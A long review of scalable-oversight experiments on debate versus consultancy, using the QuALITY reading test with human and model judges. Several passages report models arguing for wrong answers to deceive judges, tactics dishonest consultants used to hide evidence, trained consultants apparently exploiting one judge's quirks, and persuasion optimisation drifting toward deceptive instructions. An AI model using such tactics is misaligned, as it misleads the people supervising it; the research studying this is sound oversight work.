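The two-turn study was a weak test of Christiano's prediction. It gave judges the rebuttals that the first study lacked, and the rebuttals made no difference. But each writer responded only once, to an argument someone else had written months earlier. Judges couldn't ask questions, and nobody had to defend a claim a second time.

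Parrish and colleagues now think the questions explain more of debate's failure to help judges. The arguments they examined involved two broad kinds of question. In some, one answer was plainly true and the other false, and the writer defending the true one could point to facts in the text. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers might be partly right. It would be hard for debate to produce a clear winner in such cases, and the researchers thought it might do better on highly technical tasks. But the questions can't be the whole explanation, because debate did help on the same reading test when judges couldn't see the story.

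In an update to his post, Bowman wrote that the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task and not with so little time and discussion.

### Five minutes with an AI assistant

The third experiment of 2022 kept a time limit but let participants converse with an AI assistant. Bowman and colleagues gave them five minutes to answer a four-option QuALITY question with the story on the screen. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model trained with RLHF to be helpful. It had the whole story in its input but received the question only if the participant typed it in. The 100 questions in each condition were a random sample from QuALITY's validation set, including easy ones, whereas the debate experiments had concentrated on questions with a tempting wrong answer.

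Four participants averaged 48.6% on their own. The researchers excluded a fifth, who was an unusually fast reader. The model alone scored 59.2%, or 66.9% when the researchers had it reason step by step 20 times and used the reasoning that a second model rated highest. Participants working with the model averaged 76.8%.

Combining the four participants' answers, with more weight for the more confident ones, raised the score to 86.0%. The same kind of vote had barely helped when they worked alone, where it produced 50.0%. The best comparison for these votes is the 93.5% that a majority vote of untimed readers scored in QuALITY's own checks. On that basis the assistant closed most of the gap:

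(86.0 − 50.0) / (93.5 − 50.0) = 36.0 / 43.5 ≈ 0.83

Participants also had a better sense of when they were right. Their average confidence rose from 38% to 75%, close to their actual accuracy with the assistant.

Participants used the assistant largely to find things in the passage. One participant said the most reliable strategy was to ask a question and then demand a quote from the passage that contained the answer. When the assistant paraphrased instead, participants picked out a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", and searched the story for it. They found the assistant less useful on questions of interpretation, where it was more likely to make things up or rely on weak evidence. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the same kind of question made debate difficult.

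People can benefit from help even under a time limit. Skimmers improved when they could ask an assistant where to look, just as judges in the single-turn study improved when writers gave them snippets. But Bowman and colleagues didn't test giving participants good quotes without a conversation, so it's unclear how much being able to ask questions helped.

Each participant dealt with a single unreliable source, but this was not consultancy, because the assistant had no assigned answer to defend and its errors were ordinary mistakes. A participant who adopted all its answers would have scored about 59%, or at most 67% with the more elaborate prompting. The participants scored higher, which suggests that they caught some of its errors, but they never faced an assistant that was trying to persuade them of a wrong answer.

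The setup is closer to open consultancy, because the assistant was free to give whichever answer it favoured. But nobody had trained it to convince a judge on these questions. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that such training could make an assistant more likely to mislead a hurried reader.

Bowman and colleagues list further reasons for caution. Participants learned the correct answer after every question, which let them discover which strategies worked, but nobody could give them this feedback on questions whose answers are unknown. Leaving out the fast reader also made it harder to notice when the assistant was no help. On the other hand, participants did all the questions with the assistant first, so any benefit from practice would have favoured working alone.

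Bowman's group moved away from time limits in its main debate work. In a 2023 talk, Bowman described a primary test that hid the story from judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also hid the story.

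## Experiments that hide the passage from judges

In 2023 and 2024, researchers in New York, in London and at Anthropic ran four sets of experiments in which judges could not look at the story. In all four, judges did well above chance after a debate. Three of the four also tested consultancy, and judges usually did better after debate. The debaters were either people or models from the generations of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 3, which newer models have long surpassed.

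### Human debaters, 2023

Michael and colleagues had 19 people act as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Between February and August 2023 they completed 413 sessions. Each person judged at most one question per story, because judging a debate would reveal part of the plot. In some sessions GPT-4 argued in place of people, but the judges were always human.

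People were paid by the hour rather than for results, but leaderboards ranked them by their average score in each role. A debater's score was log₂ of the final probability the judge gave to the debater's answer. Extra rounds carried no penalty for debaters, so a debater who expected to lose had no reason to end the debate sooner.

| Who argued | Protocol | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
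|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

When people did the arguing, judges were wrong in 16% of debates and 26% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 68% of the length of consultancies.

Since stopping at once with 50% on each answer earns −1, only the debates between people were worth the judge's time by this measure. It may seem odd that judges could be right 74% to 80% of the time and still score below −1, but the rule punishes overconfidence heavily. Suppose a judge always finishes 95% sure and is right 80% of the time:

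0.8 × log₂(0.95) + 0.2 × log₂(0.05) ≈ −0.92

Deducting 0.05 for each of three extra rounds lowers this score to −1.07. If the same judge had reported 80% every time, the score before the deduction would have been −0.72. The real judges were overconfident in all four conditions when they put 90% or more on an answer. Even in debates between people, judges' verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

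Human consultants were good at deceiving the judge, succeeding 40% of the time when they defended the wrong answer. A dishonest consultant probably couldn't raise that to 50% by refusing to say anything useful and leaving the judge to guess, because an honest consultant has no reason to refuse, so the refusal would reveal the dishonesty. The participants met regularly to discuss tactics. They advised dishonest consultants to seem cooperative and to claim that the story contained no evidence for the other answer. They advised judges to ask for quotes from parts of the story that the consultant had avoided, choosing the lines at random if necessary.

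GPT-4 was much worse at this. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer as a consultant, and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that one clumsy lie was enough to show judges that the answer was wrong, but that judges could never be fully sure GPT-4 was honest when it was. It was also a weak debater. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people.

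When skilled people argued instead of GPT-4, judges were more accurate in debate (84% instead of 78%) and less accurate in consultancy (74% instead of 80%), though neither change is statistically significant. Michael and colleagues find this trend encouraging because, if it is real, debate will become more valuable as models get better at arguing. But GPT-4 differed from the student debaters in more than skill.

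### The argument over a ten-point difference

The difference between human debate and human consultancy has a p-value of 0.04. If the two protocols were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time. With samples of 154 and 96, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 20 points.

One sceptical reader considered this a negative result presented as a positive one. The four conditions allowed six comparisons of accuracy, but Michael and colleagues reported a significant difference for only one, and the reader saw no sign of an adjustment for multiple comparisons. The data collection also had weaknesses. The researchers introduced consultancy only in June 2023, when the mix of participants had changed, and they often ran several debates about the same story. After they adjusted for differences between judges, the p-value was 0.0487, just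 under the usual threshold of 0.05.

Julian Michael replied that the team had cared about this comparison from the start and had expected a clear difference there. That is a reasonable answer, since a comparison chosen in advance needs less correction than one picked out afterwards. Michael also thought the experiment was likely to understate the benefit of debate. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was having read a story that takes about half an hour to read, and a determined judge could keep questioning a consultant for as long as necessary. Each debate took about two hours of people's time, which kept the sample small. The suspicion of spin isn't very convincing either, because the same group had reported its two 2022 failures in the papers' titles.

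A second member of the team argued that better judging would raise the figure for debate, and guessed that careful judges could get at least 90% right. Two of the authors had judged 36 of the human debates between them without a mistake. The guess is plausible, but picking out the best judges afterwards would make any protocol look better, and these two had inside knowledge of the experiment.

On its own, the experiment is fairly weak evidence that debate beats consultancy. A larger experiment with model debaters provided better evidence a few months later.

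### GPT-4-Turbo as debater, 2024

Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the debater and made it more persuasive with best-of-16 sampling. It produces each speech as follows:

1. The debater writes 16 versions of the speech.
2. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which can't see the story, reads each version next to a placeholder reply that merely asserts the opposing answer.
3. The debater uses whichever version makes that copy most confident in the debater's answer.

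The procedure never uses the correct answer, so it selects only for persuasiveness. Consultants wrote their speeches in the same way.

Each of the two debaters could write 150 words per round and the consultant 300, so over three rounds the judge read at most 900 words of argument under either protocol. The word limits were necessary because model judges preferred longer arguments, even when they were worse. Model judges also tended to favour an answer because of its position on the page, so they judged every debate twice, with the order of the debaters swapped.

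Khan and colleagues started with 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. Selecting them for accuracy would have required knowing the right answers, which real supervisors won't have. In the final test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

| Judge | Unaided | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
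| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The unaided figure for people is only an approximate baseline because it comes from a separate run with 24 different questions. Their accuracy with the full text is also uncertain. If it is between 89% and 100%, debate recovered 70% to 97% of the gap between unaided and full-text accuracy, and consultancy recovered 45% to 62%.

GPT-4-Turbo scored 54% after consultancy mostly because it agrees so readily. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that it sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which keeps a judge's score close to 50%. Debate's 22-point advantage over consultancy with this judge therefore exaggerates how much a second debater would help a judge who is harder to sway. The 10-point advantage with human judges is a better guide, and it matches the difference Michael and colleagues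 found.

In some sessions the human judges could question the debaters or the consultant, and in others they only read a finished transcript. Judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy both with questions (p = 0.048) and without (p = 0.001). The researchers were surprised that being able to ask questions made no difference to accuracy in debate.

Khan and colleagues also ran seven smaller experiments with human judges while refining the design. The questions, prompts and amount of sampling varied, but the results were consistent, which is more convincing than any single p-value. Debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both, and accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92%.

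The judges were also more cautious than those at New York University and tended to be underconfident after debates, so their confidence helped identify which verdicts to trust. When Khan and colleagues discarded every verdict below 75% confidence in debates without judge questions, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges got 94% of those right. Combining the verdicts of up to six judges on the same question, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%.

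### Persuasiveness and accuracy

When developers use debate on questions that nobody can answer, they can't measure the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues therefore measured debating skill by persuasiveness, which is how often a judge picks the answer a debater defends. This can be measured without knowing the right answers. Two debaters argue each question twice, swapping answers the second time, so that neither benefits from an easier side.

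They then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, which chess players use. A debater with rating *E*₁ should beat one with rating *E*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

Across the model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling was rated 141, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with the same sampling was rated −60. Given this 201-point gap, GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of debates between them.

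Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models, with varying amounts of sampling and revision, and rated them in a tournament. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions. The higher the debater's rating, the more often the judge chose the right answer. Separate ratings for the two sides help explain why, since debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters.

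More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate, because the extra sampling improved their case for wrong answers more than their case for right ones. Khan and colleagues think the improvement was uneven because RLHF had already made the models good at defending true claims, which left more room to improve at defending false ones.

Some of the decline is unavoidable arithmetic. Let *a* be how often the judge believes a consultant defending the right answer, and *b* how often the judge believes one defending the wrong answer. Then

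consultant's win rate = (*a* + *b*) / 2

judge's accuracy = (*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2

A consultant who always wins has *a* = *b* = 1, so the judge's accuracy must be 50%. Until consultants reach that point, accuracy could still rise with persuasiveness if *a* grew faster than *b*, but in this experiment *b* grew faster. Debate has no such limit, because when a debater meets a copy of itself, one of the two always loses. Open consultancy doesn't have one either, because a consultant could win every time by always choosing the right answer.

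The trend for debate also appeared when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. Human judges were less accurate when either of two lower-rated models debated, which gives the trend some further support. But a debater's rating depended more on the language model than on the sampling, and Arnesen and colleagues describe the trend as ambiguous among GPT-4-level debaters. Khan and colleagues call their result weak evidence about debate at its best. The trend from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 might not continue once debaters argue far better than any person.

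### Training models to win debates

Best-of-16 sampling only selects among speeches that a model can already write. To supervise a model through debate, developers would have to train it on the judge's verdicts. Two projects tried this kind of training with the passage hidden from the judge.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes the earlier one, which used reinforcement learning with fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. In Anthropic's previous attempts, models had failed to engage with their opponents and had lost coherence over several rounds. Each debater therefore wrote a single statement without seeing the other side's, and tried to anticipate the obvious objections. The more strongly the judge preferred a debater's answer, the higher that debater's reward. The judge was trained at the same time, using the correct answers to the training questions.

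On 500 questions held out from training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A "blind" judge, which saw the questions and answers but no arguments, stayed at about 67% despite the same kind of training. So the benefit of seeing the arguments grew from about 6 percentage points to nearly 11.

Better judging probably accounts for most of that improvement. Training made the debaters more persuasive, and their arguments looked better to Radhakrishnan, who read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them. But the judge was not clearly more accurate with more persuasive debaters. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models of the time were not capable enough to show the effect. The project did not test consultancy, so it provides no evidence on whether debate was better than a single adviser.

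A year later, Arnesen and colleagues did find that training debaters made the judge more accurate. They trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, small even for 2024, and used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Because an untrained GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time, they first fine-tuned it on human verdicts from the two earlier projects. This made it better calibrated and gave consultancy a fairer chance. They then trained the debater in four steps:

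1. The debater learns to imitate transcripts of earlier debates by people and GPT-4.
2. It debates a copy of itself for two turns. At each of its turns it writes two alternative speeches, and the debate continues separately from each.
3. The reward for a speech is the judge's average confidence in the debater's answer at the end of the debates that follow from it.
4. The debater trains to favour the speech with the higher reward in each pair.

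The last step is a variant of direct preference optimisation, a common training method that normally records only which of two texts is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. For rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the debater should learn to prefer the first speech with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

If one speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the other 50%, the target is about 80%. If the figures are 51% and 50%, the target is about 52%, so near-ties have very little influence on the training.

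During this self-play, the debater's win rate against other versions of the same model rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 HARD questions rose by 4 percentage points, far too much to be explained by chance. The self-play itself never used the correct answers. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, and their win rate rose from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

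After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, while consultants mostly repeated themselves. In the consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in their first. Arnesen and colleagues then had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models. The debaters' win rates with the two judges were almost perfectly correlated (0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. The consultants may have learned to exploit quirks of one judge.

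Arnesen and colleagues also tested two stronger forms of consultancy in which the judge gets a case for each answer. The accuracies are averages over the stages of training.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | The case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, neither written in reply to the other | 75% |
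| Debate | Both cases together, with replies | 77% |

Debate beat single consultancy by 9 points. Double consultancy, in which neither side sees the other's speeches, beat single consultancy by 7, so most of the benefit apparently came from having a case for each answer. Rebuttal, which the original proposal for debate relied on, added at most 2 points, and one-turn debates without rebuttal did as well as two-turn debates. Models this small may have been bad at rebutting each other.

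### Hidden passages since 2024

Few later experiments have hidden the passage from judges. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) used Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They improved the debaters' instructions without changing the models. They began with 35 short instructions in seven families, such as appeals to logic, authority or emotion. Over 20 generations, they repeatedly discarded the less persuasive half and had a model write variations on the rest. In the example they plot, from a 7-billion-parameter model, the judge was again more accurate with more persuasive debaters (correlation 0.89).

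This is weaker support for the persuasiveness finding than the correlation suggests. The example used only ten questions. One of the seven families also consisted of deliberately bad instructions, from which the researchers kept the worst performers, and including such weak debaters makes the link between skill and accuracy look stronger. Reedi and colleagues used whichever option came next in the dataset as the wrong answer, so it was probably often easier to dismiss than the best distractor. They did not test consultancy. In the one tournament they describe in detail, the instructions to deceive overtook those to argue rationally in the last two generations, so selecting for persuasiveness may favor deception.

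By 2026, researchers had largely turned to questions that the judge can see in full. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that most positive findings about debate come from experiments that deny the judge reference material. They use expert-level questions without a hidden text. Carro and colleagues also hide no text in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between debate and consultancy on hidden passages with the leading models of 2026.

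### Whether judge models know the stories

Anyone who repeats the experiment with a model as judge would have to check whether the model had already learned the stories in training. Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had probably been trained on the stories they used, because these are in the public domain. This doesn't matter for a debater, which has the story anyway, but a judge that has learned the plot no longer has an information gap. It could answer correctly under any protocol without using the arguments, which would make debate and consultancy look more alike than they are.

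Khan and colleagues' unaided GPT-4-Turbo judge scored 48%, so there was no sign that it had memorized the answers. Claude 2 scored 67% as Radhakrishnan's blind judge, which is harder to interpret. Memorization may have contributed, but people scored 60% unaided in Khan and colleagues' experiments, presumably because the right answer sometimes sounds more plausible.

More evidence comes from research on how models learn new facts. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) chose QuALITY for *Synthetic continued pretraining* because they needed texts that ordinary training data did not cover well. They gave models the title and author with each question, but not the text. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), Llama 3 8B scored 39.5% on such a test, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. After further training on a large amount of synthetic text about the same stories and articles,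 it scored 56.2%.

The 39.5% may look like partial knowledge of the stories. To compare it with scores on two-option questions, suppose the model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest:

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.395, so *k* ≈ 0.19

With two options, the same model would score

0.19 + 0.81/2 ≈ 0.60

This is the same as the unaided score of the human judges, few of whom are likely to have read these old stories. The questions were different, so the match is partly luck, but Llama 3 could have reached its score by picking the answer that sounded most plausible, without any memory of the texts.

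Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, also assume that QuALITY is new to the models they study, which are Qwen3 and Olmo models with up to 30 billion parameters. They trained the models on the QuALITY texts before asking about them. They skipped this step for TriviaQA, a dataset of general-knowledge questions, because the models had probably seen those facts already. They don't report how well the models could answer the QuALITY questions before training them on the texts.

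These are all fairly small models, and larger ones tend to memorise more of their training data. The leading models of 2026 seem to have no published unaided scores on the two-option HARD questions. The stories and the answers to many of the questions have been online for many years, so a current model could have memorised both. Human judges who haven't read the stories would avoid this problem, as would new stories written for the experiment.

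## Why the two designs gave different answers

In the 2022 experiments, arguments did not help judges who skimmed the story, but in the later experiments, judges who couldn't see the story did much better with debate than without it. Access to the text may not explain this difference, because the experimenters also changed many other things, including what they compared debate with. The results conflict much less than they first appear to when debate is compared with the same alternative in both.

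### What changed besides access to the story

| | Single-turn, 2022 | Two-turn, 2022 | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | One | Two | Up to the judge, 2.7 on average | Three |
| Judge can ask questions | No | No | Yes | In some sessions |
| Who argues | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly student debaters, sometimes GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Who judges | Mechanical Turk workers | The better half of 32 freelancers | The same people who debate | 21 of 30 hired annotators |
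| Judges' pay | About $16 an hour, mostly bonuses | Bonuses that depend on confidence | Hourly, with a leaderboard | $35 an hour |
| Judges' preparation | Short reading test | Pilot task | Long practice and group reviews of mistakes | A week of training with answers shown |
| Time limit | 90 seconds | 5 minutes per judgment | None | None |

The studies also differed greatly in how much work went into each verdict. In the single-turn study, writers produced about 14 arguments per story, and Parrish and colleagues estimated that each story took a writer an hour. If reading the story took 20 minutes, the writer had less than three minutes for each argument. A debate between people in 2023 took about two hours of work in total. Judges who saw arguments in the single-turn study typically answered within a minute, whereas Khan and colleagues' annotators spent over 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgments,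 or more than nine minutes on each.

Feedback probably mattered less. Workers in the single-turn study learned after every question whether they had been right, but their accuracy rose by only about four points between their first ten questions and their last ten. Khan and colleagues' annotators saw no correct answers after their training week, yet did better than any other group of judges.

The later experimenters also chose clearer questions. In 2022, a question qualified if it had one tempting wrong answer that at least three of QuALITY's five timed annotators had picked or more than half of the untimed annotators had named as the best distractor. Michael and colleagues also required every untimed annotator to have answered correctly. Khan and colleagues required all the untimed annotators to agree that the question was answerable and unambiguous, and then checked by hand the questions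 they gave to human judges. These filters remove many of the questions of interpretation that Parrish and colleagues suspected made debate difficult. Some still got through, since Michael and colleagues' debaters rated the official answer as completely disputable 10% of the time.

Differences like these probably explain why judges who couldn't see the story scored higher than judges who could. Accuracy after a debate was 84% and 88% in the two main hidden-passage experiments with people, but about 72% in the single-turn study, where judges had the story. Hiding the story shouldn't improve anyone's judgment unless the story is a distraction under time pressure. The two-turn study's results are closer to the later ones than they look, because its judges could abstain. If they had guessed instead of abstaining, and half of those guesses had been right, their accuracy would have been between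 74% and 79%.

Clearer questions and better-paid judges can't easily explain why arguments failed to help in 2022, because within each experiment, judges with and without arguments came from the same pool and answered the same kind of question for the same pay. The explanation must involve the arguments themselves, the time judges had to read them, or what the judges without arguments had instead.

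### Longer debates, questions from the judge and a wider gap

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their debates worked when the earlier ones hadn't. Their debates had no fixed end, their judges could question the debaters, and hiding the story put the judges at a greater disadvantage.

The argument about length is mainly about incentives. A debater who knows that the opponent may always get another turn has a reason not to lie, and the judge has a reason to believe whatever the opponent doesn't dispute. But Khan and colleagues used three simultaneous rounds, so nobody could answer a lie told in the last one, and their human judges still did well. When the team ran debates of up to six rounds with model judges, accuracy was highest after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became a clearly worse judge after that. Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three rounds to one and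 found no significant effect.

People may benefit more from extra rounds than models do. In a third of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, Michael and colleagues' judges had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could correct their final reasoning. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many correct verdicts came just as early. Of the 16 annotators who answered Khan and colleagues' survey, none usually decided after the first round, and 44% wanted more than three rounds. Longer debates may help human judges somewhat, but a debate can work with a fixed number of rounds.

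Questions from the judge seem to matter even less. In Khan and colleagues' debates, they made no difference to human judges' accuracy, and model judges did slightly worse when a model asked questions. Michael and colleagues had concluded that questions did matter after early trials without them, in which nobody cleared up judges' basic confusions and honest debaters often stopped too soon because they overestimated how convincing their case was. But those debates ended when both debaters agreed to stop. A fixed number of rounds prevents debaters from stopping too soon, even without judge questions.

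The two-turn study is also evidence against the argument about length. If length were the main problem, the rebuttals and extra time that Parrish and colleagues gave their judges should have brought some improvement, but they didn't. However, the study allowed only one round of rebuttals, so it didn't test open-ended debate.

The remaining explanation, the judge's greater disadvantage, has the most support. Michael and colleagues suspected that judges who could skim the story learned enough from it that they paid little attention to the arguments. Nearly a quarter of the workers surveyed after the single-turn study reported ignoring the arguments. Kenton and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. On tasks with a source article, all but their weakest judge model did better after a debate than when answering alone without the article, but every judge model did better still when it read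 the article. The same debates can therefore look helpful or useless, depending on whether the judge would otherwise have had the article.

Even so, skimmers had room to improve. They scored about 73% with the story and snippets, while untimed readers scored about 90%. A good argument could have narrowed that gap by directing the judge to the right part of the story or explaining why a passage mattered. Hiding the story explains why a judge has to rely on the debate, but it doesn't explain why arguments didn't help skimmers.

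### What each experiment compared debate with

The two designs measured different benefits. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and the snippets. The hidden-passage experiments compared judges who saw a debate with judges who had either one expert or no help.

| Experiment | Judge with debate had | Other judge had | Advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
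| Single-turn, 2022 | Story, snippets, arguments | Story, snippets | −1.6 points |
| Single-turn, 2022 | Story, snippets, arguments | Story | +3.7 |
| Two-turn, 2022 | Story, snippets, arguments, rebuttals | Story, snippets | −2.6 |
| Michael and colleagues, people debating | Quotes and arguments from two sides | Quotes and arguments from one side | +10 |
| Khan and colleagues, people judging | Quotes and arguments from two sides | Quotes and arguments from one side | +10 |
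| Khan and colleagues, people judging | Quotes and arguments from two sides | Only the question and answers | +28 |

(The single-turn figures are for questions whose wrong answer had tempted both timed and untimed annotators. The two-turn figures are for the simple pay scheme and count abstentions as failures.)

The snippets made the 2022 baseline hard to beat. With an average of 2.4 snippets per argument, a judge saw up to 1,200 characters of evidence selected by two opposing writers. The average debate between people in 2023 revealed slightly less than 1,000 characters. Judges in the 2022 baseline therefore had about as much quoted text from the two sides as a hidden-passage debate would have given them, and they could also click on a snippet to read the text around it.

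If Parrish and colleagues had compared their full package with the story alone, as the later researchers compared debate with no help, they would have reported a small gain. Neither of their studies included consultancy, so nobody knows how skimmers would have done with a case for only one answer, though they might well have done worse than with a case for each. The single-turn study used two independent cases with no replies, a format that Arnesen and colleagues called double consultancy. In their experiment, this format closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate.

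### How strong a baseline consultancy is

Much of the argument for debate depends on its ten-point lead over consultancy. Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who hears only an argument for the wrong answer may do worse than one who hears nothing.

The results of Michael and colleagues show how much this matters. Judges were right in only 60% of sessions with a dishonest human consultant. If half of all consultancies were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time with an honest consultant. That is no worse than the 84% they achieved in debates, so debate's whole advantage came from sessions in which the consultant was defending the wrong answer. For a consultant who is right with probability *q*, the judge's accuracy would be

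0.88*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*)

This gives 74% when *q* is 0.5 and reaches 84% when *q* is about 0.86. By this estimate, a consultant who was right more than 86% of the time would serve the judge at least as well as a debate. The true break-even point could be lower, because judges would trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right. It could also be higher, because the questions a consultant gets wrong are probably harder than average. On the questions with a source article, Kenton and colleagues' consultant model chose the right answer 88% of the time, and judges did better with open consultancy than with the corresponding form of debate.

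Supervisors care about more than average accuracy, because supervision is most valuable when the expert is wrong. For those cases, the comparison is between 60% accuracy in consultancy and 84% in debate. A baseline that makes the expert wrong half the time exaggerates debate's average benefit in ordinary use, but it measures how well each protocol exposes a wrong answer.

Julian Michael has argued that consultancy is a reasonably strong baseline because a skilled and persistent judge is hard to deceive. He prefers to see the result as a trade-off between accuracy and effort. Judges continued consultancies for longer than debates, and they developed ways to catch liars. One was to present a version of events in which the other answer was right and see how well the consultant could disprove it. Another was to ask for evidence against the other answer. If judges asked for evidence in its favor,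 the consultant could too easily reply that the story contained none.

Experiments with models also suggest that questioning improves consultancy. When Khan and colleagues extended consultancies to six rounds, their model judges became more accurate as dishonest consultants became less persuasive, but debate didn't improve. Their main comparison stopped at three rounds, so it may have understated how accurate a judge could be with more time to question one consultant.

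But Michael's defence depends on the story being short. A consultant can quote up to 500 characters each round, about 1.8% of an average story, so a judge who demanded new passages for ten rounds could see 18% of it. If the source were a hundred times as long, the judge would see less than 0.2% of it in ten rounds, and asking for passages at random would almost certainly miss the ones the consultant was hiding.

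### Quotes helped more than arguments

Khan and colleagues directly tested which part of a debate helped the judge. GPT-4-Turbo argued and judged in three versions of the experiment. In one, the experts could only present verified quotes; in another, they could only argue in their own words; and in the standard version, they could do both. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with quotes and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone.

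Khan and colleagues' explanation is that experts defending wrong answers can lie more easily in their own words than in quotes. Adding any prose made these experts more persuasive, even alongside verified quotes. The team kept prose arguments in its main experiments because they are more natural to read and closer to how people use language models.

Parrish and colleagues had found much the same with human judges two years earlier, when snippets helped those who skimmed the story and arguments added nothing further. The two experiments differed in almost every respect, including whether the judge was a person and whether the judge could see the story, so their agreement is good evidence that quotes provide most of the benefit of a debate on this reading test. If so, the 2022 studies found no benefit from arguments largely because the judges in their baseline already had the quotes.

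Human judges in both designs also reported relying on quotes. Khan and colleagues surveyed their annotators, and 81% of those who replied said they mostly based their decisions on quotes. Parrish and colleagues surveyed 28 judges after the two-turn pilot, and many said they had relied on the snippets, more to rule an answer out than to confirm one.

A model judge's reliance on verified quotes depends partly on its instructions. Khan and colleagues found that their early judge gave invented quotes as much weight as real ones, so they rewrote its instructions to stress the difference. They then relabelled quotes in finished debates to test whether the judge responded to the labels. Its accuracy was low when they marked the honest debater's quotes as unverified and high when they marked the dishonest debater's quotes that way. A judge instructed to trust verified quotes may undervalue a sound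 argument, so the quote test doesn't prove that arguments are useless to every judge.

Two research teams also read the sessions in which human judges chose the wrong answer and recorded what went wrong. A wrong answer could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancy, Michael and colleagues | Consultancy, Khan and colleagues | Debate, Michael and colleagues | Debate, Khan and colleagues |
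|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | 74% | – | – |
| Honest side chose or used evidence poorly | 20% | 13% | 46% | 67% |
| Honest side didn't answer the opponent properly | 0% | – | 21% | 26% |
| Judge missed something clear | 20% | 11% | 38% | 25% |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 24% | 3% | 29% | 5% |

In both protocols, the most common problem was that the judge never saw the decisive passage, because a dishonest consultant withheld it or an honest debater failed to quote it. Khan and colleagues often found a line in the story that would have settled the question or refuted the opponent, but the debater had quoted something else or repeated an earlier quote. They attributed only 2% of the wrong verdicts in debates to an invalid step in the judge's logic.

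Michael and colleagues' percentages are based on very few sessions, and the figures imply 24 debates and 25 consultancies. Khan and colleagues examined 161 wrong verdicts. Both teams knew the right answer when they looked for causes, which makes a missed quote easy to spot. They also classified only the failures, but honest debaters may have missed good quotes just as often in debates that the judge got right.

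Michael and colleagues argue that as experts become more capable, debaters should find better quotes, which would reduce the main source of error in debate, while consultants should get better at hiding what counts against them, which would increase the main source of error in consultancy. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too.

### Finding evidence or making claims trustworthy

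On the evidence so far, debate helped because each side had a reason to find the passages that the other would leave out. Michael and colleagues emphasise trust instead. They think a debater's claims are more trustworthy because an opponent can refute false ones, so the judge can believe an unchallenged claim without seeing a quote for it. A consultant has no opponent, and so has to back up claims with more evidence.

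The paper's evidence for this is that consultants quoted more than debaters, yet judges did worse with consultants. The totals below are approximate because they are the average amount of new quotation per round multiplied by the average number of rounds.

| Who argued | Protocol | New quotation per round (characters) | Total per session (characters) | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 362 | 980 | 84% |
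| People | Consultancy | 402 | 1,610 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 127 | 480 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 169 | 710 | 80% |

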